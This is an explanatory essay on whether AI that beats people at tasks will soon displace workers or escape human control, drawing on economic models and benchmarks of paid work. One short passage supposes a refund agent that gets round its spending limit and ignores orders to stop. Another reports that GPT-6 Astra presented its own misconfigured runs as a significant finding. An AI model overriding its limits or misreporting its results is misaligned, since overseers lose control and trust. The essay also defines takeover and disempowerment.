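# Will AI that beats people at particular tasks displace them soon? The evidence on jobs and on human control

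## What it means for AI to displace people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat skilled people at many separate tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which more than 100 independent experts assessed the research, these systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from a short request, and answer doctoral-level science questions about as well as specialists do. This raises fears that employers will use such systems instead of workers and that people will lose control of the systems. Both are called "displacement", probably because in both cases a machine takes a person's place.

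Job loss and loss of human control can easily happen separately. A firm that replaces fifty clerks with software still controls the software, and an AI system that breaks out of a test environment may not put anyone out of work. Evidence about one is therefore mostly not evidence about the other. They are more closely connected when people hand work to AI, because someone then has to monitor what the AI does with it.

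### Beating people at a task

Narrow outperformance means doing better than skilled people at one task, or a limited set of tasks, without matching them across a whole job. For example, a chess program can beat the best human players but cannot write an article about the game.

A current language model can do many different tasks, unlike a chess program. It learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then produces text, code or commands in response to a request. The same model can draft a contract, repair a spreadsheet formula and translate a manual, although nobody built it for any of these in particular. Its skill is also uneven, unlike a chess program's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such capabilities "jagged" because the systems do very well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks, give false information at times, and struggle with unfamiliar interfaces.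 It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which test scores often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice because the tests leave out much of what makes real work complicated.

"Narrow" is therefore a slightly awkward word for a language model, but it still fits if we compare the model's abilities with everything a job requires rather than with a list of tasks. A model might beat people at two hundred tasks and fail at three. If the employer needs those three done, the model has not matched a person who can do them all.

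### Losing a task, losing a job, losing control

Task displacement happens when a machine does something that a person used to do. For example, thirty people in an office might answer customers' emails about late parcels and wrong orders. If their manager buys an AI system that drafts the replies, the staff no longer write them, but all thirty still have jobs reading, correcting and sending the drafts.

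Each of them now gets through more emails, so the manager stops replacing people who leave. Two years later there are twenty-two, though she has sacked nobody. If enough offices do the same, and others don't hire more people to make up the difference, then fewer people work in customer service because machines do part of its work. That is job displacement, and it can happen entirely through reduced hiring, which layoff figures would miss. This seems to be happening in practice. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 firms that use the company's Claude models, and people there described few layoffs but reduced hiring. All 58 firms are Anthropic's customers, so they are not a fair sample of employers.

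In a third step, the manager lets an AI system read each complaint, look up the order and pay the refund, with no one checking. The manager still has control, having chosen to hand over the work and set the goal and the spending limit, and can take the work back tomorrow. This is human-directed deployment. Loss of control starts when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. If the system found a way round the spending limit and kept paying after staff told it to stop, the office would have lost control of its refunds, even if only for an afternoon.

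Researchers usually reserve "loss of control" for much larger failures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes that report's fuller wording, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The broader sense is more useful here because it also covers small failures that people correct, provided that the size and duration of each failure are always stated. For example, a refund system that ignores its limit for an afternoon is not a catastrophe, even a small one, and it may or may not indicate how a large one would begin.

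Two more terms describe large losses of control. Autonomous takeover means that AI systems gain lasting power over decisions or resources against the will of the people responsible for them. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence step by step because they keep handing functions over, without any system seizing power. In the office, this would mean that nobody on the staff still knows the refund rules well enough to overrule the AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that a large loss of control could also come about because people deliberately release highly independent systems.

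### Agents, and two ways of using AI

The refund system is an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each step. This matters for jobs because an agent, unlike the drafting system, can finish a piece of work and not just help with it. It also matters for control, because the clerk sees a mistake in a draft before the customer does, but by the time the clerk sees an agent's mistaken refund, the money has already been paid.

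*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents at Anthropic worked six times as many hours as employees did. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees had begun building tools to monitor the agents. Junior posts also made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. Anthropic is a single firm and sells the agents, so it is a poor guide to the typical employer. But its experience illustrates how human supervision can weaken without anyone deciding to give it up.

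People can also use the same model either to automate a task, by having the AI do it in their place, or to complement their own work, by having the AI help them do it. A clerk who asks for three possible openings to a difficult letter, picks one and rewrites it is using AI as a complement. A clerk who pastes in the complaint and sends whatever the model writes is automating the task.

In the June edition of its Economic Index, a running study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) separates automated use from complementary use, which it calls "augmentation", by how the user interacts with Claude. A bare instruction such as "translate this document" counts as automation, and so does an exchange in which the user only asks for adjustments ("make it more casual"). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that 52% of conversations in November 2025 were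 complementary and 45% were automated. Anthropic (2026) took that sample for the January edition, just before it released its Opus 4.5 model. By June it reported that sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks for agents, so the November split is probably out of date.

The percentages measure who does the task and don't show whether anyone loses a job. A translator who has Claude translate a page and sends it to the client unchecked counts as an automating user, even if the translator has plenty of work.

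### How researchers score exposure

Much of the research on AI and employment relies on AI exposure, which measures how much of an occupation's work could involve AI or already does, not how many jobs are lost. Researchers estimate it mainly by rating which tasks AI could do or by counting the tasks people use it for.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rating scheme that most later work borrows. It uses O\*NET, a US government-sponsored database that breaks occupations down into about 19,000 tasks. For each task, human raters or the language model GPT-4 judged whether AI could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could do that, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is a weighted average of its tasks' scores.

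Suppose a customer-service worker spends half her time writing replies, which a model alone could speed up enough to score 1. She spends another 30% looking up orders and paying refunds, which score 0.5 because the model would need a connection to the company's systems. She spends the last 20% calming people down in person at the counter, which scores 0. Weighted by time, her exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. This score reflects the potential to save time, so it doesn't mean that she has a 65% chance of losing her job or that AI will do 65% of her work. A worker who saves time on a task may well keep it. Eloundou and colleagues say that their measure does not separate uses that help workers from uses that replace them.

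On this scheme, they estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least half. These estimates depend heavily on the 0.5 weight given to additional software. By their human raters' judgement, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone. Counting additional software in full raised that share to as much as 49%.

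Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, took GPT-4's 2023 ratings and changed nothing except the credit for tasks that need extra software or the ability to handle images. They then did the same with a newer index of their own, for which seven language models rated the tasks with recent news and research to hand, and which they adjusted towards observed use of Claude. These are the numbers of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5:

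| Credit for tasks that need more than the model alone | GPT-4's 2023 ratings (millions) | Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

The same ratings yield 5.5 million highly exposed workers or 74.1 million, depending on how much credit a speed-up gets today if the software for it does not exist yet. No observation could settle how much credit to give. Scores for individual occupations also depend on which ratings are used. With the usual credit of 0.5, court reporters drop from 0.96 on the 2023 ratings to 0.21 on the newer index, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) finds that weighting tasks by their share of working time changes which occupations are among the 25 most exposed. A headline about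 "millions of exposed jobs" means little unless all of these choices are reported with it.

In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which avoids some of the guesswork by measuring actual use. It counts a task only if the 2023 ratings score it at 0.5 or more and the task appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Fully automated use gets full weight and complementary use gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by working time. Computer programmers rank first and customer-service representatives second. Actual use falls well short of possible use in computer and mathematical occupations, where the 2023 ratings put 94% of tasks within a language model's reach and Claude covered 33%.

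A low score on this measure is hard to interpret, however. Anthropic had not seen Claude authorise prescription refills, for example, although the 2023 ratings mark that task as fully exposed. Perhaps the law prevents it, or pharmacies use some other product. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) concludes that usage counts, which depend on one platform and on who has adopted it, can complement the ratings but not replace them. Observed exposure also incorporates the 2023 ratings, so agreement between the two is partly automatic. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the general point that a measure combining usage with ratings cannot serve as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

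For its June report, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users to estimate how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were higher than observed exposure but lower than the theoretical ratings, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within twelve months. These were regular users of the product, and around 30% of them worked in computer and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment, so the level of their estimates is a poor guide to workers in general.

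### The near term, and what evidence can establish

"Near term" means roughly the next one to five years, counted from December 2026 to the end of 2031. That is long enough for employers to reorganise an office or stop recruiting for it. It is also close to the period covered by *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which looks ahead to 2030. Even over that period, the report's scenarios range from stagnation to faster progress than today's. A person can accept claims about what AI will do to work or to human control by 2050 and still expect little change by 2031.

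The kinds of evidence on jobs and human control differ in what they can establish. Economic theory shows what would follow under stated conditions, and the history of past occupations shows how older machines affected workers. Experiments that give AI to some workers at random can establish a cause, though only for the tasks and tools in the trial. Tests of AI working alone and risk evaluations show what a system can do in a particular set-up. A real incident also shows that something can happen, but not how often. Records from freelance markets and payrolls show trends. To find the causes, economists usually compare workers who are more exposed to AI with those who are less exposed, which is difficult when change is slow. Anthropic notes that nobody needed sophisticated statistics to see what COVID-19 did to unemployment, whereas the effects of AI may look more like those of the internet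 or of trade with China. Employers' and workers' own accounts are good evidence of their plans and opinions but weaker evidence of causes, since a manager may credit AI with cuts she would have made anyway. Forecasts are also opinions, but readers can check them later against what happened.

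## Theory: why beating people at a task may or may not cost them the job

Economists usually analyse automation by treating a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which an employer can give to a person or to a machine. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known version of this task model in papers from 2018 and 2019. In the model, an employer hands a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply, and this affects workers in three ways:

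- **Displacement effect:** workers lose the task, so the firm needs less labour for each thing it makes.
- **Productivity effect:** the product gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend what they save on something else, and both create demand for the tasks that people still do.
- **New-task effect:** technology creates work that nobody did before, such as repairing computers.

Automation can raise or lower the demand for labour, depending on which of its effects are larger. It always lowers labour's share of output, according to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a short summary of this research. But total wages can still rise if output grows enough. Suppose a firm pays out 60% of its revenue in wages, and only 50% after it automates. If its revenue has grown by half, it pays 25% more in wages than before.

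### How many people a cheaper service needs

Suppose an office employs thirty clerks to answer customers' emails for online shops. The shops pay per email, and the office's only cost is wages. An AI system takes over a share *s* of the labour in each email and costs *k* per email to run, measured as a share of the old cost of an email. Each email now needs 1 − *s* times as much labour as before and costs 1 − *s* + *k* times as much. If wages stay the same and the office passes on all its savings, the price falls in the same proportion as the cost.

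How many more emails the shops then send depends on the demand elasticity, *e*, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is constant, the number of emails grows by a factor of (1 − *s* + *k*)^(−*e*). Multiplying this by the labour in each email gives employment relative to before:

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *s* + *k*)^(−*e*)

Suppose the AI takes over 40% of the labour and costs 5% of the old price. The price then falls to 65% of what it was. With an elasticity of 0.5, the shops send 24% more emails, each email needs 60% of the old labour, and employment falls to 74% of its old level, or about 22 clerks. With an elasticity of 1, it falls to 92%, or about 28 clerks. With an elasticity of 2, it rises to 142%, or about 43 clerks. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.19. This is above 1 because at an elasticity of 1 the shops spend the same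 total as before, and about 8% of it now pays for the AI.

The next table shows what happens as the AI does more of the work while its cost stays at 5% of the old price.

| Share of the labour AI takes | Employment if *e* = 0.5 | Employment if *e* = 1 | Employment if *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.42 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 95% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 2.78 |
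| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, employment grows fivefold and then collapses. The price cannot fall below the cost of the AI, so the number of emails cannot exceed 400 times the old number, but the labour in each one keeps shrinking towards zero. Employment therefore goes to zero as *s* approaches 1, whatever the elasticity. An occupation could grow for years while AI took over more and more of its work, so that growth would be weak evidence that the jobs were safe.

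The elasticities here are illustrative rather than estimated, and the other assumptions can easily fail. If the office faces little competition and keeps all the savings as profit, the price doesn't fall, the shops send the same number of emails, and 18 clerks remain. If it passes on half the savings, about 26 remain even with an elasticity of 2. A constant elasticity is also implausible for very large price cuts, since shoppers with lost parcels won't write 400 times as many emails just because replies are cheap. The shops might also buy the AI system themselves and stop paying the office. A manager can stop hiring this month, whereas new customers may take years to appear. And the formula covers only one service, so it leaves out any jobs created where the shops spend their savings.

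A bad AI system can be worse for the clerks than a good one. If the AI takes over 40% of the labour but costs 38% of the old price, each email is only 2% cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 2, only about 19 clerks keep their jobs, because there is hardly any productivity effect to offset the displacement.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Wages don't stay fixed either, partly because automation changes who is able to do a job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers transformed, accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Software took over different parts of the two jobs, though a simple count of exposed tasks would suggest the same future for both because both involved a lot of routine work. Accounting clerks lost mostly easy work, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problems that require training. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled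 work, such as computing prices, and kept the counting, weighing and stocking.

Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson explain this by assuming that each worker must be able to do every task that remains in the job. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify for the rest, and their competition pushes pay down. If it takes over the easiest, fewer people qualify, so the occupation shrinks and pays better. They found the same pattern across 303 occupations, using descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018. Apart from the effect of difficulty, occupations that gained tasks grew and those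 that lost tasks shrank.

AI that outperforms experts at their most difficult work could therefore increase the number of people in an occupation. A lawyer might keep her job but face many more competitors for it. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the same distinction helps explain the transition now beginning. If so, some of the harm from AI would show up in experienced workers' pay rather than in employment figures.

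Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the decline in accounting clerks. Their model assumes a demand elasticity above 1, but firms may already have had most of the bookkeeping they wanted, so cheaper bookkeeping meant fewer clerks. Their framework also assumes that the people in the occupation keep the remaining tasks, so it can't describe a job in which no tasks remain.

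### Bottlenecks

The tasks that people keep also limit how much AI can raise output. Suppose AI instantly does the tasks that used to take 80% of a worker's time. The other 20% takes her as long as before, so she can finish at most 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times as much in a day. If the AI takes a tenth as long as she did, she can finish only 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as much. Speeding up the AI cannot get her past five times, but automating half of her remaining work would raise the limit to ten.

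This only partly protects her colleagues. If each of them produces five times as much, the firm still needs all of them only if customers buy five times as much.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole economy and call the slow tasks "weak links". They assume that tasks are complements, meaning that a lot of one task cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. In a simple version of their model, total output is

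*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one task can replace another. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, this becomes 1 ÷ (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). If both tasks have an output of 1, the total is 0.5. If AI makes the output of the first task infinite, the total rises only to 1, which is the output of the second. Slides on the model from Stanford (2026) give a striking example: software is about 2% of GDP, so infinite software would make people only about 2% richer.

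Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These numbers are preliminary. To estimate which tasks machines took over in each year, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

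Many AI researchers expect much faster growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes this disagreement largely to weak links, which economists consider serious constraints. An optimist can accept the arithmetic and still expect AI to take over the remaining tasks soon. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains will not come until AI can do the vast majority of the weak links. He also thinks that weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. For example, AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system long before AI transforms the economy.

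Slow growth in the economy as a whole would not protect any particular occupation. An industry that makes up 2% of GDP could lose most of its staff without much effect on national output.

### When the tasks in a job depend on each other

Automating part of a job can make the remaining work more valuable if that work is a bottleneck. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, so one bad task can spoil the whole product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who keeps the beat only most of the time. The O-ring idea comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who named it after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

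Suppose a worker divides twelve hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of the output is the four qualities multiplied together. The output is worth 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as she did, she can spend four hours on each of the other three, and the output is worth 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192. The value more than doubles, although the machine is no better than she was. Even a machine that did its task with a quality of only 2 would raise the value to 128.

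Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation for this reason. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks one at a time, overstate displacement when tasks are complements. A customer-service worker with an exposure of 0.65 might end up better paid if the remaining 0.35 is what customers value most. She would lose this protection if AI could also do that part.

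Automation may also arrive in large steps even if AI improves smoothly. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may need to automate several tasks together for any of the automation to be worthwhile. One reason, according to *Workflows and Automation*, is that doing a task can keep a worker good at related tasks. A clerk who decides difficult refunds might keep reading ordinary complaints that AI could read, because her judgement would get worse if she stopped. Output changes very little when a firm automates the first few tasks in such a group, and much more when it automates the rest.

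Another reason is that passing work back and forth between people and AI takes time and effort. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several in a row. A firm might give AI a step that a person does better because AI already does the steps before and after it. If either of these papers is right, small effects on jobs in the first years of AI use are a poor guide to the size of later ones.

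### Is there always more work to do?

Food production employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, but this decline did not cause mass unemployment, because people found work in new and growing industries. People have often feared that machines would leave them too little work. Economists call the reasoning behind this fear the lump-of-labour fallacy, because it treats the amount of work in an economy as fixed.

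The history is good evidence against the claim that people must work less simply because AI does more. But it doesn't show whether people or AI will do the new work. Former farm workers moved into tasks that tractors could not do. If AI can learn new tasks as quickly as they appear, employers may give those tasks to AI as well. The shift out of farming also took a century. Over a few years, the amount of work in one occupation may be close to fixed, which is what a low demand elasticity means.

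Workers displaced by AI may also end up in worse jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models an economy like those of Latin America, where around half of workers have informal jobs without legal protection. In the model, when AI substitutes for formal workers, a fall in its price reduces demand for them, and some move into informal work. When AI complements formal workers, the same fall in price creates formal jobs. Unemployment figures would understate the harm in the first case, because people who move into informal work are still employed.

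### Comparative advantage and the wage it pays

A stronger argument for optimism applies even if AI is better than people at everything. It relies on comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 contracts or 20 letters, while a person can produce one contract or one letter in an hour. The AI is far better at both, but every letter it writes uses computing that could have produced five contracts, whereas a person who writes a letter gives up only one. As long as computing is scarce, it makes sense to use it for contracts and leave the letters to people.

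Comparative advantage guarantees people some useful work, but the work may not pay enough to live on. If an hour of computing costs $10 and the AI writes 20 letters in that time, each letter costs 50 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that for the same letter. Someone who writes one letter an hour therefore earns at most 50 cents an hour. If the price of computing falls to $1 an hour, she earns at most 5 cents.

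Restrepo (2025), who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, works out the long-run version of this argument in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, including physical work through machines, and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, such as the arts and hospitality, which does not.

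In his model, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. If AI and people each specialised in different parts of it, as Ricardo's principle might seem to imply they should, the human part would stay roughly the same size while the AI part grew, and it would hold back everything else. People can still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves. In both cases their wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them. As computing grows, labour's share of national income approaches zero.

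This doesn't have to make workers poorer. Restrepo also proves that, in his model, total wages never fall below their level before such AI existed. If they did, a group of workers could set up a separate economy without AI and earn what they had earned before. With AI making most other things so cheap, 50 cents might buy more than an hour's pay does today.

However, the proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A separate economy would also need land and energy, and would have to bid for them against the owners of the AI. Restrepo thinks this would do limited damage because AI would help expand the supply of such resources, but he does not prove it. His result also covers only the total, so some workers could lose most of their pay while others gained. Whether a person had enough to live on would depend on her skills, the price of housing, food and energy,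 and whether she owned any of the computing or received a share of its income.

The transition could be gradual or abrupt. If computing is scarce, employers automate each task slowly, as they can afford to, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, a task can disappear from people's jobs as soon as an algorithm can do it. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do may then earn a large premium, but they lose it when AI can do the last of those tasks. High pay in an occupation could therefore be a sign that it is the next bottleneck firms want to remove.

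Restrepo gives no date for any of this, and economists disagree about the speed. In a map of the debate published by the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil places the economist Anton Korinek among those who expect large, rapid and mostly harmful effects on workers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) forecasts that AI will add only modestly to economic growth for at least that long, even if its capabilities keep growing very fast.

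Restrepo's figures give a rough sense of how far away his long run might be. He estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The world's computers would then match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far too few to replace the world's workforce. But the brain estimates are very uncertain, the supply of computing is growing, and AI may be able to do many jobs with much less computing than a brain uses. The less computing AI needs, the sooner computing could become cheap enough to push wages down.

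## Tests of AI alone on paid work

In the theory above, the effect on jobs depends heavily on how much of the work AI can take over. One way to measure this is to give an AI system a piece of paid work to do without human help and check whether the result is good enough to sell. Such a test is usually harder than a licensing exam, because the system has to deliver a finished product and a customer can reject it for a single serious flaw.

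### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 projects that freelancers have already completed. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) hired experienced freelancers, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork, and bought samples of their past work, such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. Each project comes with a brief, the files needed for the work and the freelancer's finished product. The projects are worth $143,991 in total, an average of about $600, although half cost $200 or less. They took the freelancers 29 hours on average.

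An AI agent gets the brief and the files and attempts the whole project. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. There is no partial credit, so an animation that is perfect except for its last ten seconds probably counts as a failure.

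Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement among them. This is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems, because evaluators agree easily when almost all the work fails. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The standard is also strict. The freelancer's own work passes automatically, and the leaderboard has no score for a second freelancer working from the same brief. Some competent people would presumably fail too, so human performance on this test may be well below 100%.

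The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work whose results take months to judge, and work that involves dealing with people, which would exclude the clerks in the earlier examples who answer customers' emails. They also left out work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that this tilts the index towards images, video and sound, which AI models handle less well than text. The index may therefore understate what AI can do with reports and spreadsheets.

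### From 6 projects to 99

The best score has risen very quickly. The numbers of projects below follow from the percentages.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% (reported) | 99 |

Some accounts give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could judge only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model.

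The 41.3% comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article that reproduces the top of the leaderboard for 10 November, the day after Anthropic announced Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, and the previous version of Fable, 5.1, fourth with 17.9%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi also singles out Fable 5.2's gain on the index as large and important, but doesn't give the figure. With 240 projects, chance could easily move a score of 41.3% by six points in either direction. That is far too little to explain Fable 5.2's lead, but chance could easily explain the gap between second and third place, which is a single project.

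The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, calculates that the best score doubles every three months. The figures fit this, but the pace cannot last because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. In the first tests, according to Brand and Burnham, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. In the July tests, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work so that the first could revise it. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the earliest agents and still scored only about 4%. Fable 5.2 also scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1. Most of the recent gain is therefore probably due to the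 models, unless the conditions changed again between those two tests.

The automation rate doesn't show whether the AI is cheaper than the freelancer. The July tests capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, its 38 successes would have cost about $950 each, more than the freelancers' average price. The true cost was lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose caps that most projects would not reach. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price than for the previous versions. But a client would also have had to pay for Fable 5's 202 failures, and for someone to pick out the 38 successes.

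### Which projects AI finishes

At the launch in October 2025, the successes were mostly logos, advertisements, written reports, data retrieval, sound effects and separating a voice from music. Manus earned $1,720 of the $143,991, or 1.2%, according to Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index*. It succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, so those projects paid less than average.

The failures had several overlapping causes. About 46% of the failed projects were of poor quality, and 36% were incomplete or malformed, with missing files or videos that broke off early. Another 18% had technical faults such as corrupt files, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape from one view to the next. In one project, an agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring. It ignored the picture and sent back two new rings, which didn't match each other.

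By July the work looked much better but still wasn't always good enough. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far more convincingly than earlier models had, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work and judged that a client would not accept any of them. These systems failed on at least five projects in six, so the examples are a poor guide to the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed.

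The false bathroom picture also shows why the index still relies on human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores matched human scores for earlier models. But it passed far more of the newer models' projects than people did, 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. To detect the false picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and AI agents are still weak at using such software. The AI judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it can help to track progress even though its percentages are wrong.

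### Office work

Two other tests use tasks that professionals wrote for the purpose, and both come closer to ordinary office work.

OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a customer's quote from a price spreadsheet. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and either choose the better one or call it a tie. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties).

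APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each takes an expert about two hours. The AI has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files. For example, it might have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains another client's papers and other countries' privacy laws. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts. This is easier than judging a 3D model, so the scores are probably more reliable than those the AI judge gave freelance projects. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, but Mercor had used AI to help make the tasks harder, so they may be less typical of work in the three professions.

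In the same month, the best AI systems scored 74% on one test of paid work, 30% on another and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The tests differ too much for these scores to be compared directly. GDPval supplies a tidy set of files and mostly requires documents, which suits language models. Experts then choose the better of two pieces of work, and they might prefer one even if a client would send both back. About 5% of GDPval's tasks have also become easier over time. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

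The testing company Artificial Analysis has also run newer models on GDPval-AA, its version of GDPval, where Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2. An AI judge compares the models' work only with each other's, so the results can show which model is better but not how often either matches a professional.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the results against a rubric, a list of the requirements they would expect a human employee to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

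AI scored an average of 65% on the Epoch tasks, but Hong and colleagues say that staff would have rejected or revised every one of the results if a person had submitted them. AI did each task about two-thirds well, so Epoch could not hand over two-thirds of a job to it. An employer could do that only if AI completed about two-thirds of the tasks to an acceptable standard.

The requirements that AI fails to meet may also be the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Even if much of such a report were sound, a reader who trusted it would learn something false.

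Even a useful draft saves less time than its score suggests. Suppose an employee takes ten hours to write a report. The AI's draft meets 65% of the requirements, but she needs two hours to check it and five to fix it, so she saves three hours, or 30%. If fixing it took eight hours, she would save no time.

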